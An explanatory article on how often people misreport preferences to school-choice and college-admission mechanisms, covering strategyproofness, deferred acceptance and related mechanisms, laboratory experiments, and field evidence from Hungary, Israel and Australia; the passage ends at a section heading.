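# How often people misreport their preferences in real mechanisms

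## Truthful reports, misreports and the mechanisms that use them

People misreport their preferences when they tell an institution that will act on their answer something other than what they want. School districts ask families to rank schools, medical graduates and hospitals rank each other, voters mark ballots, and survey researchers ask people which policies or products they prefer. In economics, a mechanism is the rule that turns such reports into an outcome, such as a school assignment or an election winner. Economists who work on mechanism design, the study of these rules, have long asked which of them give people a reason to answer truthfully. In newer, more empirical work, researchers test whether people answer truthfully when they have that reason.

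Institutions ask people to report their preferences because they have no better way to learn them. In an ordinary market, prices ration scarce goods. Che, Grenet and He (2025) explain in *Allocating Students to Schools* that public schools charge no tuition, so a district has to ration seats at a popular school by some other method. A plain lottery ignores how much each family wants the school, and a rule that favors the nearest families makes them compete for homes near it. Districts therefore collect a rank-order list of schools from each applicant and combine the lists with priorities. A school's priorities are its fixed ordering of applicants, based on factors such as siblings already enrolled, distance from home or test scores. Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) note in *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match* that organizers of such systems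 must act on reported preferences, even though people often have strong incentives to lie about them and nobody can observe the true ones in the field.

Sometimes a person can benefit from a false report. Rees-Jones and Shorrer (2023), in *Behavioral Economics in Education Market Design*, recount that when organizers announced a central match for American medical internships around 1951, critics saw that students could suffer for ranking highly the hospitals they liked but had little chance of joining. The organizers changed the procedure. In other cases, people wrongly believe that a false report will help them. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) notes that this can happen when a new mechanism looks deceptively familiar and participants apply rules of thumb that do not suit it. People may also misreport because they do not care about part of their list. An applicant who is sure that a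 school will reject her may give no thought to where she ranks it, or whether she lists it at all. The word misreport covers all of these cases, so it does not imply dishonesty.

### Strategyproofness

A mechanism is strategyproof if no one can ever get a better outcome by misreporting, whatever the others report. Write Pᵢ for the true preferences of person i, P′ᵢ for any other list that i could submit, P₋ᵢ for everybody else's reports, and φᵢ for the place that the mechanism gives to i. The mechanism φ is strategyproof if, for every person and all possible lists,

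φᵢ(Pᵢ, P₋ᵢ) Rᵢ φᵢ(P′ᵢ, P₋ᵢ)

where Rᵢ stands for "is at least as good, by i's true preferences, as". The phrase "at least as good" matters a great deal for what follows, because it leaves room for misreports that do no harm. The opposite of strategyproof is manipulable: some misreport sometimes pays. Neither term describes what participants notice. People can face a strategyproof mechanism and fail to see that truth is their best report, and economists devised a stricter property, obvious strategyproofness, with that gap in mind.

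Ordinary elections with three or more candidates cannot be strategyproof. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved this in the 1970s for rules that pick a single winner from ranked ballots without using chance. If at least three candidates can win and voters may rank them in any order, every such rule is either manipulable or a dictatorship, in which one voter's favorite always wins. The theorem does not apply to school assignment, because the standard models assume that students care only about their own seats. A student is then indifferent between any two assignments that give him or her the same seat, so not every ranking of the outcomes is possible. The theorem also does not apply to votes on a single scale, such as a tax rate, if everybody likes an option less the further it lies from their own ideal in either direction. In that case, choosing the median of the reported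 ideals is strategyproof.

### Two mechanisms on one example

Suppose schools A, B and C have one seat each, and all three give student 1 the highest priority, then student 2, then student 3. Students 1 and 2 prefer A, then B, then C. Student 3 prefers B, then A, then C. All three students would rather attend any of the schools than none.

Immediate acceptance (IA), also known as the Boston mechanism after a school district that used it and later dropped it, makes every admission final at once. In each round the students who have no seat apply to the next school on their lists, and each school fills its remaining seats with that round's applicants in order of priority. If all three students report truthfully, the rounds go like this:

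1. Students 1 and 2 apply to A, and student 3 applies to B. A admits student 1 and rejects student 2. B admits student 3.
2. Student 2 applies to B, which has no seat left.
3. Student 2 applies to C and gets in.

Student 2 ends up at their last choice, even though B ranks student 2 above student 3, who has its seat. If student 2 instead ranks B first, B has two applicants in the first round and admits student 2 on priority, and student 3 goes to C. The false report moves student 2 from their third choice to their second. Reporting truthfully hurt student 2 because they applied to A in the first round, and by the second round B had permanently given its seat to a student with lower priority. Under IA, a family therefore has to guess how popular each school will be and decide whether its favorite is worth the risk.

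Deferred acceptance (DA), which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, keeps every admission provisional until the end. In each round the students without a provisional seat apply to the next school on their lists. Each school compares the new applicants with those it already holds, keeps the ones with the highest priority up to its capacity, and rejects the rest. With the same truthful lists:

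1. Students 1 and 2 apply to A, and student 3 applies to B. A holds student 1 and rejects student 2. B holds student 3.
2. Student 2 applies to B. B now holds student 2 and rejects student 3.
3. Student 3 applies to A, which keeps student 1.
4. Student 3 applies to C. Nobody is without a seat, and all admissions become final.

Student 2 gets B by telling the truth, and the failed application to A did not hurt the student's chances at B. The reason no lie can help is easy to see in this example because all the schools rank the students alike. Each student gets the school they listed highest among those that still have seats after students with higher priority are placed, and a student's own list does not affect which schools those are. The guarantee also holds when schools rank students differently, but the proof is much harder.

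Deferred acceptance is strategyproof only for the side that proposes, which in school choice is the students. The organizers of the internship match had arrived at essentially the same procedure by trial and error a decade before Gale and Shapley, but with the hospitals proposing. Rees-Jones and Shorrer point out that, despite early claims to the contrary, the match was not strategyproof for students until the economist Alvin Roth helped to redesign it.

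Misreports under DA can be harmless. Suppose student 3 puts A last and submits B, C, A. B rejects student 3, who then gets C, the same seat a truthful report would have brought. Misreports can also hurt the student. Suppose student 1 submits B, A, C, perhaps because A seems too much to hope for. Student 1 gets B, and A goes to student 2, even though student 1 had the first claim on A. Strategyproofness does not prevent either misreport. *The Mechanism Is Truthful, Why Aren't You?* (Hassidim, Marciano and colleagues, 2017) reviewed evidence from markets in several countries and found that a substantial percentage of participants did not report their true preferences to DA.

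Top trading cycles (TTC) is one of two other strategyproof mechanisms that come up often in this research. Each student points to their favorite school that still has a seat, and each school points to its highest-priority remaining student. Students in any closed loop of pointers take seats at the schools they point to and leave, and the remaining students repeat the process. No reassignment could then make one student better off without making another worse off, but a student may lose a seat to someone with lower priority at that school.

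Random serial dictatorship puts the participants in a random order and gives each in turn the highest-ranked remaining place on their list. It is strategyproof because a participant's list does not affect which places remain when their turn comes.

Most school systems that centralized their assignment have adopted deferred acceptance (DA). Che and colleagues name New Orleans as the only exception, and it used top trading cycles (TTC) for just one year before switching. They say districts prefer DA because TTC is hard to explain to parents, and because parents may not tolerate losing a seat to a child with lower priority. But DA can leave two students who would each rather have the other's seat.

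### Caps on the length of lists

The guarantee for DA depends on applicants being free to list every school they would accept. If lists in the example are capped at two schools and everyone submits their true top two, student 3 lists B and A, loses both to students with higher priority, and ends up with no school while the seat at C stays empty. Student 3 would have gotten that seat by listing B, then C. Haeringer and Klijn (2008) work through a similar case with four students in *Constrained School Choice* and explain that, under a cap, applicants to DA or TTC typically have no report that is best whatever the others do.

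Part of the guarantee still holds under a cap. Haeringer and Klijn prove that an applicant cannot lose, and may gain, by putting the schools on their list in true order. The correctly ordered list would be the full true preferences of a hypothetical applicant who found no other school acceptable. DA without a cap is strategyproof, so no other list, including the same schools in a different order, could get that applicant a better school. The real applicant ranks those schools the same way, so reordering them cannot help the real applicant either. A cap therefore gives people a reason to be strategic about which schools they list, but not about the order.

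Caps on list length are common. When Haeringer and Klijn wrote, New York City families could rank at most 12 of about 500 high school programs, and about a quarter of students used all 12 places. According to Che and colleagues, Paris allows applicants to rank 8 schools where a district typically offers between 10 and 17, and Chilean college applicants may list 10 of 1,400 programs. The American residency match, which had more than 5,000 first-year programs in 2022, charges extra for lists of more than 20 programs and accepts no more than 300.

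A cap on list length does not change incentives when it does not bind, and in theory an applicant with unused slots should list every acceptable school. Che and colleagues still warn against treating a short list as truthful. Writing a list takes effort, and applicants may leave out programs they think are out of reach, or stop adding programs once they feel sure of being admitted. Rees-Jones and Shorrer cite a formal result by Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez that DA with a cap is still less manipulable than common procedures, such as IA, that give heavy weight to first choices.

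### What studies count as a misreport

Studies publish a "misreporting rate", or its complement, the truth-telling rate, and they do not all mean the same thing by it. Much depends on what data the researchers have. There are at least five quantities in use:

- Any departure from the true order. The submitted list has to match the person's complete preferences, with no acceptable school missing. To apply this test researchers must know those preferences in full, which they mostly do only in experiments that create them by paying a stated sum for each outcome.
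- A departure among the schools listed. Only the order counts, and omissions do not. A standard between these two, which Che and colleagues call weak truth-telling, also requires that the person prefer every listed school to every unlisted one.
- A dominated choice, meaning a report that can never do better than another available report and sometimes does worse. Admissions records occasionally reveal one without any knowledge of tastes, as when an applicant ranks a program without a scholarship above the same program with one.
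- A self-reported misstatement. Researchers ask people in a survey whether the list they submitted matched what they wanted.
- A consequential misreport, which changes the outcome for the person who made it, with everyone else's reports held fixed.

The three students show how much these can differ. They submit the following lists under DA, with no limit on list length and shorter lists allowed.

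| Student | True order | Submitted list | Departs from true order | Misorders listed schools | Dominated choice | Consequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A, C, B | yes | yes | no | no |
| 2 | A, B, C | A, B | yes | no | no | no |
| 3 | B, A, C | B, C, A | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Rate | | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The students get A, B and C respectively, exactly as they would with truthful lists. Student 1 has the first claim on A, so the order of the other two schools can never matter. Student 2 has only one student ahead and is certain of A or B, so leaving out C can never matter. Student 3's list could have mattered. If students 1 and 2 had both listed only B, A would have stayed free, and student 3 would have gone to C despite preferring A. Student 3's list is therefore a dominated choice, although it did not change the outcome here.

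The dominated-choice column also depends on what the students know. Its verdicts treat the priorities as known. If a researcher instead assumed that the students did not know their priorities, each of the three lists could have hurt the student who submitted it, and the rate would be 3 of 3. If the students were asked whether they had misreported, anywhere from none to three could say yes. Student 2 may not consider leaving out an irrelevant school a misstatement, and student 3 may not remember putting A last on purpose.

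If student 1 instead submits B, A, C and the other lists are unchanged, dominated choices rise to 2 of 3 and consequential misreports rise to 1 of 3, because student 1 loses the best seat. The two broadest measures stay the same, with departures from the true order at 3 of 3 and misordering at 2 of 3, even though this is the only misreport that harms anyone.

Rees-Jones and Shorrer note that counting only consequential misreports relies on information that nobody has when writing the list. Student 3's ordering was harmless because students 1 and 2 happened to want A and B. An applicant with some hope of getting into a school takes a real risk by ranking it too low, even if the ranking turns out not to matter. But an applicant who rightly sees no chance of admission gives up nothing, and may understand the mechanism well.

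The choice of measure can reverse a finding. Calsamiglia, Haeringer and Klijn (2010) ran a school-choice experiment with and without a cap on the length of lists. More subjects manipulated their preferences under the cap, mostly by including a safety school, so the cap made subjects less truthful when truthfulness is measured by whether they submitted their complete true order. But Rees-Jones and Shorrer report that subjects under the cap were also more likely to rank the schools they did list in their true order, which makes them more truthful by that measure.

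## Laboratory experiments with assigned preferences

In a laboratory, researchers can assign preferences to people by paying them different amounts for different outcomes. Economists usually call these induced preferences. The experimenter tells a subject that a seat at school A pays £55, a seat at school B pays £40, and so on down to £2 for the last school. The subject submits a rank-order list, a computer runs the mechanism on everybody's lists, and the subject receives the payment for the school he or she got. Anyone who prefers more money to less should want the schools in the order of the payments, so any other list is a misreport.

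Admissions records, by contrast, can mislead if the submitted lists are treated as families' true preferences. Chen and Sönmez (2006), in *School choice*, quote an evaluation of the schools in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which used IA. The evaluation reported that 75% of entering students got their first choice. But IA gives families a reason to list first a school they can get, so the 75% counts students who got the school they listed first and doesn't show how many missed the school their parents wanted most.

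### Three mechanisms compared

In Chen and Sönmez's experiment, groups of 36 subjects competed for 36 seats at seven schools. Each subject had high priority at one school, their district school, and low priority at the rest. Subjects knew how many seats each school had and how much they would earn for a seat there, but nothing about each other's preferences. Each subject faced one mechanism and ranked all seven schools only once, so no one could learn from earlier rounds.

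Chen and Sönmez used two sets of payments, one in which subjects' preferences were unrelated and one in which they overlapped, as when many families want the same few schools. They ran two sessions for each combination of mechanism and payments, with 432 students in total. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026) later reused the overlapping version and describes how it works. A school's value to a subject is the sum of an amount for quality (high for two of the seven schools), a small bonus if the school is within walking distance, and a random amount for personal taste.

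In Guillen and Veszteg (2019), *Strategy-proofness in experimental matching markets*, 72% of subjects reported their preferences truthfully under deferred acceptance with one set of payments and 56% with the other. The rates were 50% and 43% under top trading cycles, and 14% and 28% under immediate acceptance.

Theory predicts the low rates of truthful reporting under IA, where subjects can often gain by misreporting. But DA and TTC are both strategyproof, so incentives cannot explain why between 28% and 57% of subjects misreported under them, or why more subjects reported truthfully under DA than under TTC. Chen and Sönmez tested whether subjects would find their best report without prompting, and many did not.

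Calsamiglia, Haeringer and Klijn later wrote that the experiment had played an important role in convincing Boston to replace IA. They also questioned part of the analysis. Chen and Sönmez had run only two sessions per combination, so they shuffled lists between sessions to create extra, artificial markets, and conclusions about which mechanism serves students best can depend on how the lists are shuffled. This dispute does not affect the truth-telling rates, which are calculated directly from the lists.

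### Copying the payment table

A truthful list does not show that a subject understands the mechanism. Subjects in these experiments can see their assigned preferences, so one who has no idea what to do can copy the order of the payments, which happens to be a best report under DA.

Guillen and Veszteg tried to find out how much truth-telling comes from subjects copying the preference order they are assigned. They recruited 209 students at Waseda University in Tokyo and put each in a market with three computer players and four one-seat schools. The schools paid ¥1,000, ¥500, ¥200 and ¥50, and the subject had top priority at the ¥500 school. Some subjects faced ordinary DA or TTC. Others faced a reversed version in which the mechanism started from the bottom of each list, so the best report was the true order reversed. The instructions for the two versions differed by a few words, mainly "lowest"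 for "highest".

Under ordinary DA, 68% of subjects submitted the true order. Under reversed DA, only 16% submitted the upside-down list that served them best, while 31% submitted the true order, which earned them ¥500 instead of ¥1,000. Under ordinary TTC, 46% submitted the true order. Under reversed TTC, 26% submitted the upside-down list and 22% the true order. Guillen and Veszteg conclude that about half of the truth-telling under DA and TTC is naive, because roughly half as many people submit the true order when it costs them money.

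The reversed versions may simply be harder, although subjects did about as well on a quiz about reversed DA (71% solved it) as on one about ordinary DA (64%). Listing the worst school first goes against a strong habit, so someone could understand ordinary DA and still get confused by the reversed one. "About half" is therefore a rough estimate. Answers to follow-up questions also suggest that many subjects misunderstood the incentives. Across all four mechanisms, 61% of subjects said they would reconsider their list if they knew the computers' favorite schools, even though this information could not have changed their best report. Only 14 of the 209 subjects chose the best report and also answered three such questions as someone who understood the incentives would.

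### Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance

If many people are truthful without understanding why, a mechanism might get truthful reports without being strategyproof. The main test of this idea uses a variant of DA designed to prevent cases in which two students would each rather have the other's seat. The three students from the earlier example can show how such cases arise. Students 1 and 2 still prefer A, then B, then C, and student 3 still prefers B, then A, then C. School B ranks them 1, 2, 3 as before, but school A now puts student 3 first, then student 1, then student 2. DA runs as follows:

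1. Students 1 and 2 apply to A, and student 3 applies to B. A holds student 1 and rejects student 2. B holds student 3.
2. Student 2 applies to B, which holds student 2 and rejects student 3.
3. Student 3 applies to A, which holds student 3 and rejects student 1.
4. Student 1 applies to B, which holds student 1 and rejects student 2.
5. Student 2 applies to C and gets in.

Students 1 and 3 end up at their second choices and would both gain from a swap. They missed their first choices because student 2 applied to B. That application pushed out student 3, who pushed out student 1, who pushed student 2 back out of B, so student 2 gained nothing by applying there. Economists call such a student an interrupter.

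Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA), which the economist Onur Kesten proposed in 2010, asks students in advance whether they would waive priorities that do them no good. After running DA, it finds the last interrupter who consented, deletes the school where that student was an interrupter from the student's list, and runs DA again. It repeats this until no consenting interrupters remain. Here it deletes B from student 2's list. Student 1 then gets A, student 3 gets B, and student 2 gets C as before. Student 2 is no worse off but now has justified envy, because student 3 holds a seat at B that student 2 wanted and had higher priority for.

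EADA is manipulable, although a beneficial misreport is hard to find. In *School Choice with Consent*, Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten (2022) found more truth-telling under EADA than under DA, although they had expected less. They ran the experiment online with 500 participants, five one-seat schools and payoffs from 25 points for the first choice to 3 for the last. Participants kept the same preferences for 20 rounds, always ranked all five schools, and could see everyone's preferences and priorities. The experimenters did not tell them whether truthful reporting was their best strategy.

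Under DA, 43.88% of lists were truthful, against 67.03% under EADA. The EADA figure pools three versions. The truthful share was 70.93% when students could opt in to the waiver, 68.17% when they could opt out, and 62.20% when the waiver was compulsory. Only 6% of assignments under DA were Pareto efficient, meaning that no student could be made better off without making another worse off, compared with 80% under compulsory EADA.

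Cerrone and colleagues suggest two reasons why people were more truthful under EADA even though it is manipulable. The first is that EADA is complicated enough that participants could not see how to manipulate it and told the truth instead, which fits Guillen and Veszteg's account of copying. The second is that participants saw less to gain from lying when they did well under the mechanism. Two of the five roles gained little or nothing from EADA, and participants in those roles were much less truthful. But the compulsory version improved assignments most and had the lowest truth-telling rate of the three versions, so the second reason cannot fully explain the result. The experiment also used a single set of preferences and priorities, and the gap in truth-telling might be different in another market.

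### Parents as subjects

Freer and colleagues have since compared DA and EADA in another market and found no gap. Their main concern, though, was that nearly all the subjects in this literature are students, while in real school choice parents usually fill in the list. They recruited 324 parents around Colchester in England and 216 students, and put them in markets of 18 subjects with 18 seats at seven schools. A first choice paid £55 and a last choice £2, but half the students played for half the money. Subjects ranked all seven schools once. They could see each school's payment and number of seats, how many people had higher priority there, and how many had it as their favorite.

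A third of the parents faced DA, a third EADA, and a third the rank-minimizing mechanism, which ignores priorities and minimizes the sum of the ranks that students gave their assigned schools. Freer and colleagues counted a list as truthful only if all seven schools were in the assigned order. Under DA 26% of parents were truthful, compared with 29% under EADA and 23% under the rank-minimizing mechanism, differences that could easily be due to chance. Students faced only DA, and 26% of them were truthful at full stakes and 18% at half stakes. Neither rate differs significantly from the parents' rate.

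About 88% of the parents completed a comprehension quiz on their mechanism within ten minutes, and two-thirds did so at the first attempt. Freer and colleagues take this as evidence that gross misunderstanding does not explain the misreports. Guillen and Veszteg had already objected to this kind of inference. Such a quiz tests whether people can follow the steps of the procedure, and someone can do that for DA without noticing that reporting truthfully is always a best strategy.

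Subjects who were certain of a seat at their favorite school provide a more direct test, because they only had to list it first. Under DA, 1 of the 24 parents in this position failed to do so, compared with 16 of the 48 students. These numbers are small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Students also more often moved a school down because it looked out of reach. Parents and students misreported about equally often overall, but students made more of the mistakes that are easiest to avoid.

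Freer and colleagues expected people with higher cognitive ability to be more truthful under DA, since they should be better at seeing that the truth is a best report. After the ranking task, subjects took Raven's matrices, a test of completing visual patterns. Those who scored higher were less truthful, with no clear sign that this depended on the mechanism. Because of a programming error, the experimenters recorded only one of the test's three parts for one group of students, so the main analysis uses only that part for everyone. With the full test, and without that group, the link is weaker and no longer significant at the 5% level.

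Under DA, higher scorers nevertheless got slightly better schools. The two findings are consistent if people who did well on the test misreported more often but in less damaging ways. Under EADA, higher scorers got somewhat worse schools, but this difference is also no longer statistically significant when the full test is used.

Misreporting left parents with worse schools on average under every mechanism. If everyone had been truthful, the average parent would have gotten a school 2.72 places down their true list under DA, 2.44 under EADA and 1.66 under the rank-minimizing mechanism. With the lists parents actually submitted, the averages were 2.84, 2.74 and 2.35. DA's average changed little, while EADA lost most of its advantage over DA. Justified envy, which DA rules out when everyone is truthful, affected 14% of parents under DA, 29% under EADA and 51% under the rank-minimizing mechanism.

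### Misreports that change nothing

Freer and colleagues also counted the misreports that changed a parent's own assignment, by replacing one false list at a time with the true one and running the mechanism again. Under DA, 14 of the 108 parents (13%) made such a misreport, between a fifth and a sixth of those who misreported. The share of all parents was 27% under EADA and 47% under the rank-minimizing mechanism. No parent gained under DA or EADA, although at least one profitable misreport existed under EADA. Under the rank-minimizing mechanism, 6% of parents gained and 41% lost. The parents who hurt themselves under DA ended up an average of 2.4 places lower on their true list.

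*School Choice with Appeals* (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Ortega, September 2026) makes the same comparison between DA and IA in a larger experiment. It assigned 1,022 participants to one of the two mechanisms, with or without a right to appeal afterwards. Each market had seven students and three schools with two seats each, so one student always missed out unless an appeal succeeded. Participants played ten rounds in changing roles, ranked all three schools every time, and knew everybody's preferences and priorities. By the strictest count, which requires the full list to match the assigned order, 29% of lists in rounds without appeals were truthful under DA, the strategyproof mechanism, and 28% under IA.

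About 92% of misreports under DA left the participant's assignment unchanged, and the rest all made it worse. Under IA, almost two-thirds of misreports changed the assignment. Roughly a quarter of all IA misreports helped the participant, and nearly two in five hurt.

Appeals gave participants a reason to be more truthful under IA, because listing an ambitious school first is less risky when an appeal may win them a better place. As in England, they could appeal only to schools they had ranked above the one they got. An appeal succeeded if the school had admitted someone with lower priority, and in some sessions other appeals also had a 10% chance of success. Truth-telling under IA rose to 39% with either rule, compared with 32% and 33% under DA. Cerrone and colleagues regard the increase as firmly established only for the version with the extra 10% chance, because the increase under the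 other rule did not pass a more cautious test that treats each session as one observation.

Some of the 92% comes from the market that the experimenters built. If everyone else is truthful, participants in four of the seven roles have nothing to gain or lose by misreporting under DA, because they get the worst outcome that their priorities allow whatever list they submit. One student, for example, is certain of a seat at his or her least favorite school and cannot get into either of the others, so all six possible lists lead to the same seat.

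Whether most misreports under DA are harmless depends on the preferences and priorities in the market, and Freer and colleagues note that nobody has proved a general result. In Guillen and Veszteg's experiment, for example, subjects had a safe second choice and could always get their first choice by ranking it first. Of the 50 who faced ordinary DA, 16 misreported, and 14 of those lost half of the top payment, most by ranking the safe school first.

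### Why the rates differ so much

Later authors cite Rustamdjan Hakimov and Dorothea Kübler's 2021 survey of experiments on school choice and college admissions for how widely truth-telling varies even under strategyproof mechanisms. Freer and colleagues put the range for DA at 16% to above 90%, but the 16% is a mistake. It is the share of Guillen and Veszteg's subjects who found the upside-down list under reversed DA. Under ordinary DA, 68% of their subjects told the truth. The lowest rate for ordinary DA in the experiments described here is 18%, among Freer and colleagues' own low-stakes students.

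Freer and colleagues cite two experiments for the upper end. In *Boston versus deferred acceptance in an interim setting*, Featherstone and Niederle (2016) used small markets, one of them with five students and three schools, and let subjects play repeatedly with feedback. The other experiment is by Joana Pais and Ágnes Pintér. Guillen and Veszteg give its rates as 67–82% under DA and 87–96% under TTC, so the figure above 90% seems to belong to TTC.

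| Experiment | Schools | Rounds | Knowledge of others' preferences | Truthful under DA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Featherstone and Niederle | 3 | several | how likely each preference is | above 90% |
| Guillen and Veszteg | 4 | 1 | none | 68% |
| Chen and Sönmez | 7 | 1 | none | 56–72% |
| Cerrone and colleagues (2022) | 5 | 20 | full | 44% |
| Cerrone and colleagues (2026), no appeals | 3 | 10 | full | 29% |
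| Freer and colleagues, parents | 7 | 1 | how many favor each school | 26% |
| Freer and colleagues, students | 7 | 1 | how many favor each school | 18–26% |

Information about the competition looks like the best single explanation. In most of these experiments, subjects were less truthful when they could see how many others wanted the same school. Comparisons between separate experiments are weak evidence because so much else differs. But Pais and Pintér (2006), in *School Choice and Information*, varied the information within one experiment and found that subjects were much more likely to be truthful when they did not know the others' payoffs. A best report under DA does not depend on anyone else's preferences, so the extra information can only lead people away from it. Information can also change which mechanism produces more truthful reports. Chen, Liang and Sönmez (2016), in *School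 choice under complete information*, repeated the 2006 experiment with its overlapping preferences but gave subjects complete information, and subjects were truthful more often under TTC than under DA.

The number of schools matters less than chance alone would suggest. A randomly ordered list would be truthful one time in six with three schools and one time in 5,040 with seven, yet the 2026 experiment with three schools has one of the lowest truth-telling rates in the table. Practice doesn't reliably increase truth-telling either. Featherstone and Niederle's subjects had plenty of practice and were truthful, but in the EADA experiment truth-telling dropped sharply over the first few rounds and then levelled off.

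Instructions could explain some of the spread, since Guillen and Veszteg cite earlier experiments in which advice, right or wrong, easily swayed most subjects. The rate also depends on how researchers define a misreport. A careless ordering below a safe school counts as one if every position must match the assigned preferences, but not if researchers check only the positions down to the safe school.

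### From the laboratory to real school districts

Within one experiment, subjects face the same payments and priorities under each mechanism, so a clear difference in behavior is due to the mechanism. The comparisons are therefore more trustworthy than the rates, but some of them don't hold in other markets. The truth-telling rate was 28 to 58 percentage points higher under DA than under IA in Chen and Sönmez's experiment, and one point higher in the 2026 experiment without appeals. In Featherstone and Niederle's market, where the truth is a subject's best report under IA as long as the others are truthful too, the rates were similarly high under both mechanisms. EADA's advantage over DA appeared in one experiment but not in the next.

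The truth-telling rates themselves are a poor guide to how many families misreport in a real district. Laboratory subjects get their preferences from a table a few minutes before they report them. They can easily copy their true preferences, which probably raises the rates. But they also have little time, no counselor to ask and at most £55 at stake, which may lower the rates. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

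The results for parents in Colchester partly answer this objection. Parents fill in real school applications, and their overall rate of misreporting under DA was close to the students'. But with only 108 parents, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. The parents were also ranking made-up schools for money, so the comparison tests the effect of the type of subject but not of the artificial setting. Rees-Jones and Skowronek came closer to real conditions by running their experiment with medical students who had just submitted real lists to the residency match.

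## Admissions records in which a misreport is visible

Outside the laboratory, researchers can spot some misreports where applicants can rank the same program twice, once with funding and once without. Both versions have the same courses and degree, but the funded one costs the student less. If an applicant ranks the unfunded version above the funded one, or lists only the unfunded one, researchers can be fairly sure the list is a misreport, whatever the applicant thinks of the program.

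Letting people rank a program separately with and without a scholarship is useful because someone may prefer program A with a scholarship to program B, but prefer B to paying full tuition at A. That person can report this order only if A appears on the form twice.

Shorrer and Sóvágó (2018), in *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, illustrate the method with a list that a Hungarian college applicant might submit:

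1. Biology at Eötvös Loránd University, unfunded
2. Applied economics at Corvinus University, unfunded
3. Biology at Eötvös Loránd University, funded
4. Mathematics at Eötvös Loránd University, funded

This applicant ranked unfunded biology above funded biology and left out funded applied economics, which Corvinus offers. Hungary uses a version of DA, so if the applicant's grades are good enough for funded biology, the applicant gets the unfunded biology place at the top of the list and pays tuition for a degree that could have been free. Ranking the funded place first would have carried no risk under DA, so both misreports are dominated choices.

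To count the consequential choices, researchers correct one list at a time, as in the laboratory studies. They have to guess where the funded version belongs on the list, so they report a range. The low figure usually comes from putting it just above the unfunded version, and the high figure from putting it at the top. The high figure probably includes some people who actually preferred the place they got.

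### How many applicants pass up funding

Israeli psychology departments adopted DA in 2014 for admission to their graduate programs. Before that, departments phoned applicants in three rounds, and an applicant still on the waiting list of a favorite program had to decide whether to risk waiting for it or accept a safer offer. In *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer examined the first two years of the new match, which two of them had proposed.

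Conditions for truthful reporting were about as good as an organizer could make them. Applicants could rank as many positions as they liked, and every email and letter about the match included advice to submit true preferences. Departments never saw the lists, so applicants could not impress a department by asking for an unfunded place. The scholarships were prestigious and had no conditions, and those for master's students ranged from about $2,000 to $23,000 a year. If an applicant ranked only one version of a program, an on-screen warning appeared.

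The match had 970 applicants in 2014 and 964 in 2015. A misreport about funding could be visible only in the 704 lists that included an unfunded place at a program that also had funded ones. In 137 of those lists (19.5%), the applicant ranked an unfunded place above its funded counterpart or left the funded one out, and the two errors were about equally common. Trouble with the website doesn't seem to be the reason. In a survey after the 2015 match, 8% of respondents mentioned a technical problem, compared with under 4% of those who had visibly misreported.

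About 100,000 people apply to bachelor's programs in Hungary each year, and 64% of the students admitted between 2009 and 2014 received a tuition waiver. The application fee depends on the number of programs listed, so applicants who list a program without a waiver can add the version with one for free. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023) found in *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* that 11% of applicants gave up a free chance of a waiver.

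In the Australian state of Victoria, universities offered many courses at both a full fee of about A$17,000 a year and a reduced fee of about A$7,000, with the government covering the rest. Artemov, Che and He (2017), in *Strategic ‘Mistakes’*, studied applications from 2007. They restricted the sample to people who listed fewer than the maximum of 12 courses, since the cap did not force these applicants to leave anything out. They counted only omissions of the reduced-fee version and ignored the order of the two versions, because the clearinghouse could make an applicant one full-fee offer and one reduced-fee offer. Of the 2,915 applicants who listed a full-fee course that also had a reduced-fee version, 1,009 (35%) left out the reduced-fee version at least once.

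The 35% is so high partly because it is a share of only the Victorian applicants who listed a full-fee course, and few did. The 1,009 who misreported were only 3.6% of the 27,922 applicants who listed fewer than 12 courses. Likewise, the Israeli misreports were 19.5% of the lists on which one could be visible but only about 7% of all lists.

*Stable Matching with Mistaken Agents* (Artemov, Che and He, 2023) compares the three countries. Its Hungarian numbers come from a 2020 draft, and its Israeli numbers leave out the earlier list of anyone who applied in both years.

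| Country | Applicants whose misreport would be visible | Visible misreports | Consequential, as a share of visible misreports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 92,777 | 15,653 (17%) | 669–1,479 (4–9%) |
| Australia | 2,915 | 1,009 (35%) | 14–201 (1–20%) |
| Israel | 672 | 130 (19%) | 3–10 (2–8%) |

### What the misreports cost, and who gains

In all three countries, most of the visible misreports changed nothing for the people who made them. In Israel, this is partly because departments filled only 60 funded places in two years, so most applicants who passed up funding would not have received it anyway.

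Waivers are much more common in Hungary, where the consequential share is higher in the published study than in the table. Shorrer and Sóvágó estimate that 12.3–18.7% of the dominated choices left the applicant with a worse outcome, and that the average loss was $6,600. At the 11% rate, this means that 1.4–2.1% of all applicants lost something by passing up a waiver. The average loss was large relative to the Hungarian minimum wage, which was about $4,000 a year in 2013. The 2018 draft of the study, which covered high-school seniors applying in 2013 and 2014, had much lower estimates, with a consequential share of 5.8–11.9% and an average loss of $3,000–3,500.

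The Australian range is wide because Artemov and colleagues had to guess where on the list the missing course belonged. The figure is 14 people if each applicant liked the missing course less than every reduced-fee course on the list, and 201 if it was each applicant's favorite. Even the high figure is less than 1% of the applicants with short lists, and Artemov and colleagues conclude that strategyproof mechanisms work reasonably well in practice. But an affected applicant who enrolled at the full fee, when they would have been admitted to the same course at the reduced fee, paid about A$10,000 a year extra.

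When an applicant passes up a waiver they would have won, it goes to someone else. In Hungary, the recipient tends to come from a poorer family, so these misreports move money from richer students to poorer ones.

These misreports also increase the number of people who go to college. Suppose an applicant qualifies for a funded place in biology but lists only the unfunded version. She enters the program and pays. The funded place goes to the next applicant, who listed only funded places because his family can't afford tuition. If she had listed the funded place, the program would have admitted only her. Admitting both requires room for an extra student, but Shorrer and Sóvágó note that programs usually run out of funding before space. Many applicants are in the second student's position. *The Large Core of College Admission Markets* (2020), which also uses Hungarian data, reports that disadvantaged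 applicants were 29.4 percentage points more likely than others to list only state-funded places.

### Leaving out what seems out of reach

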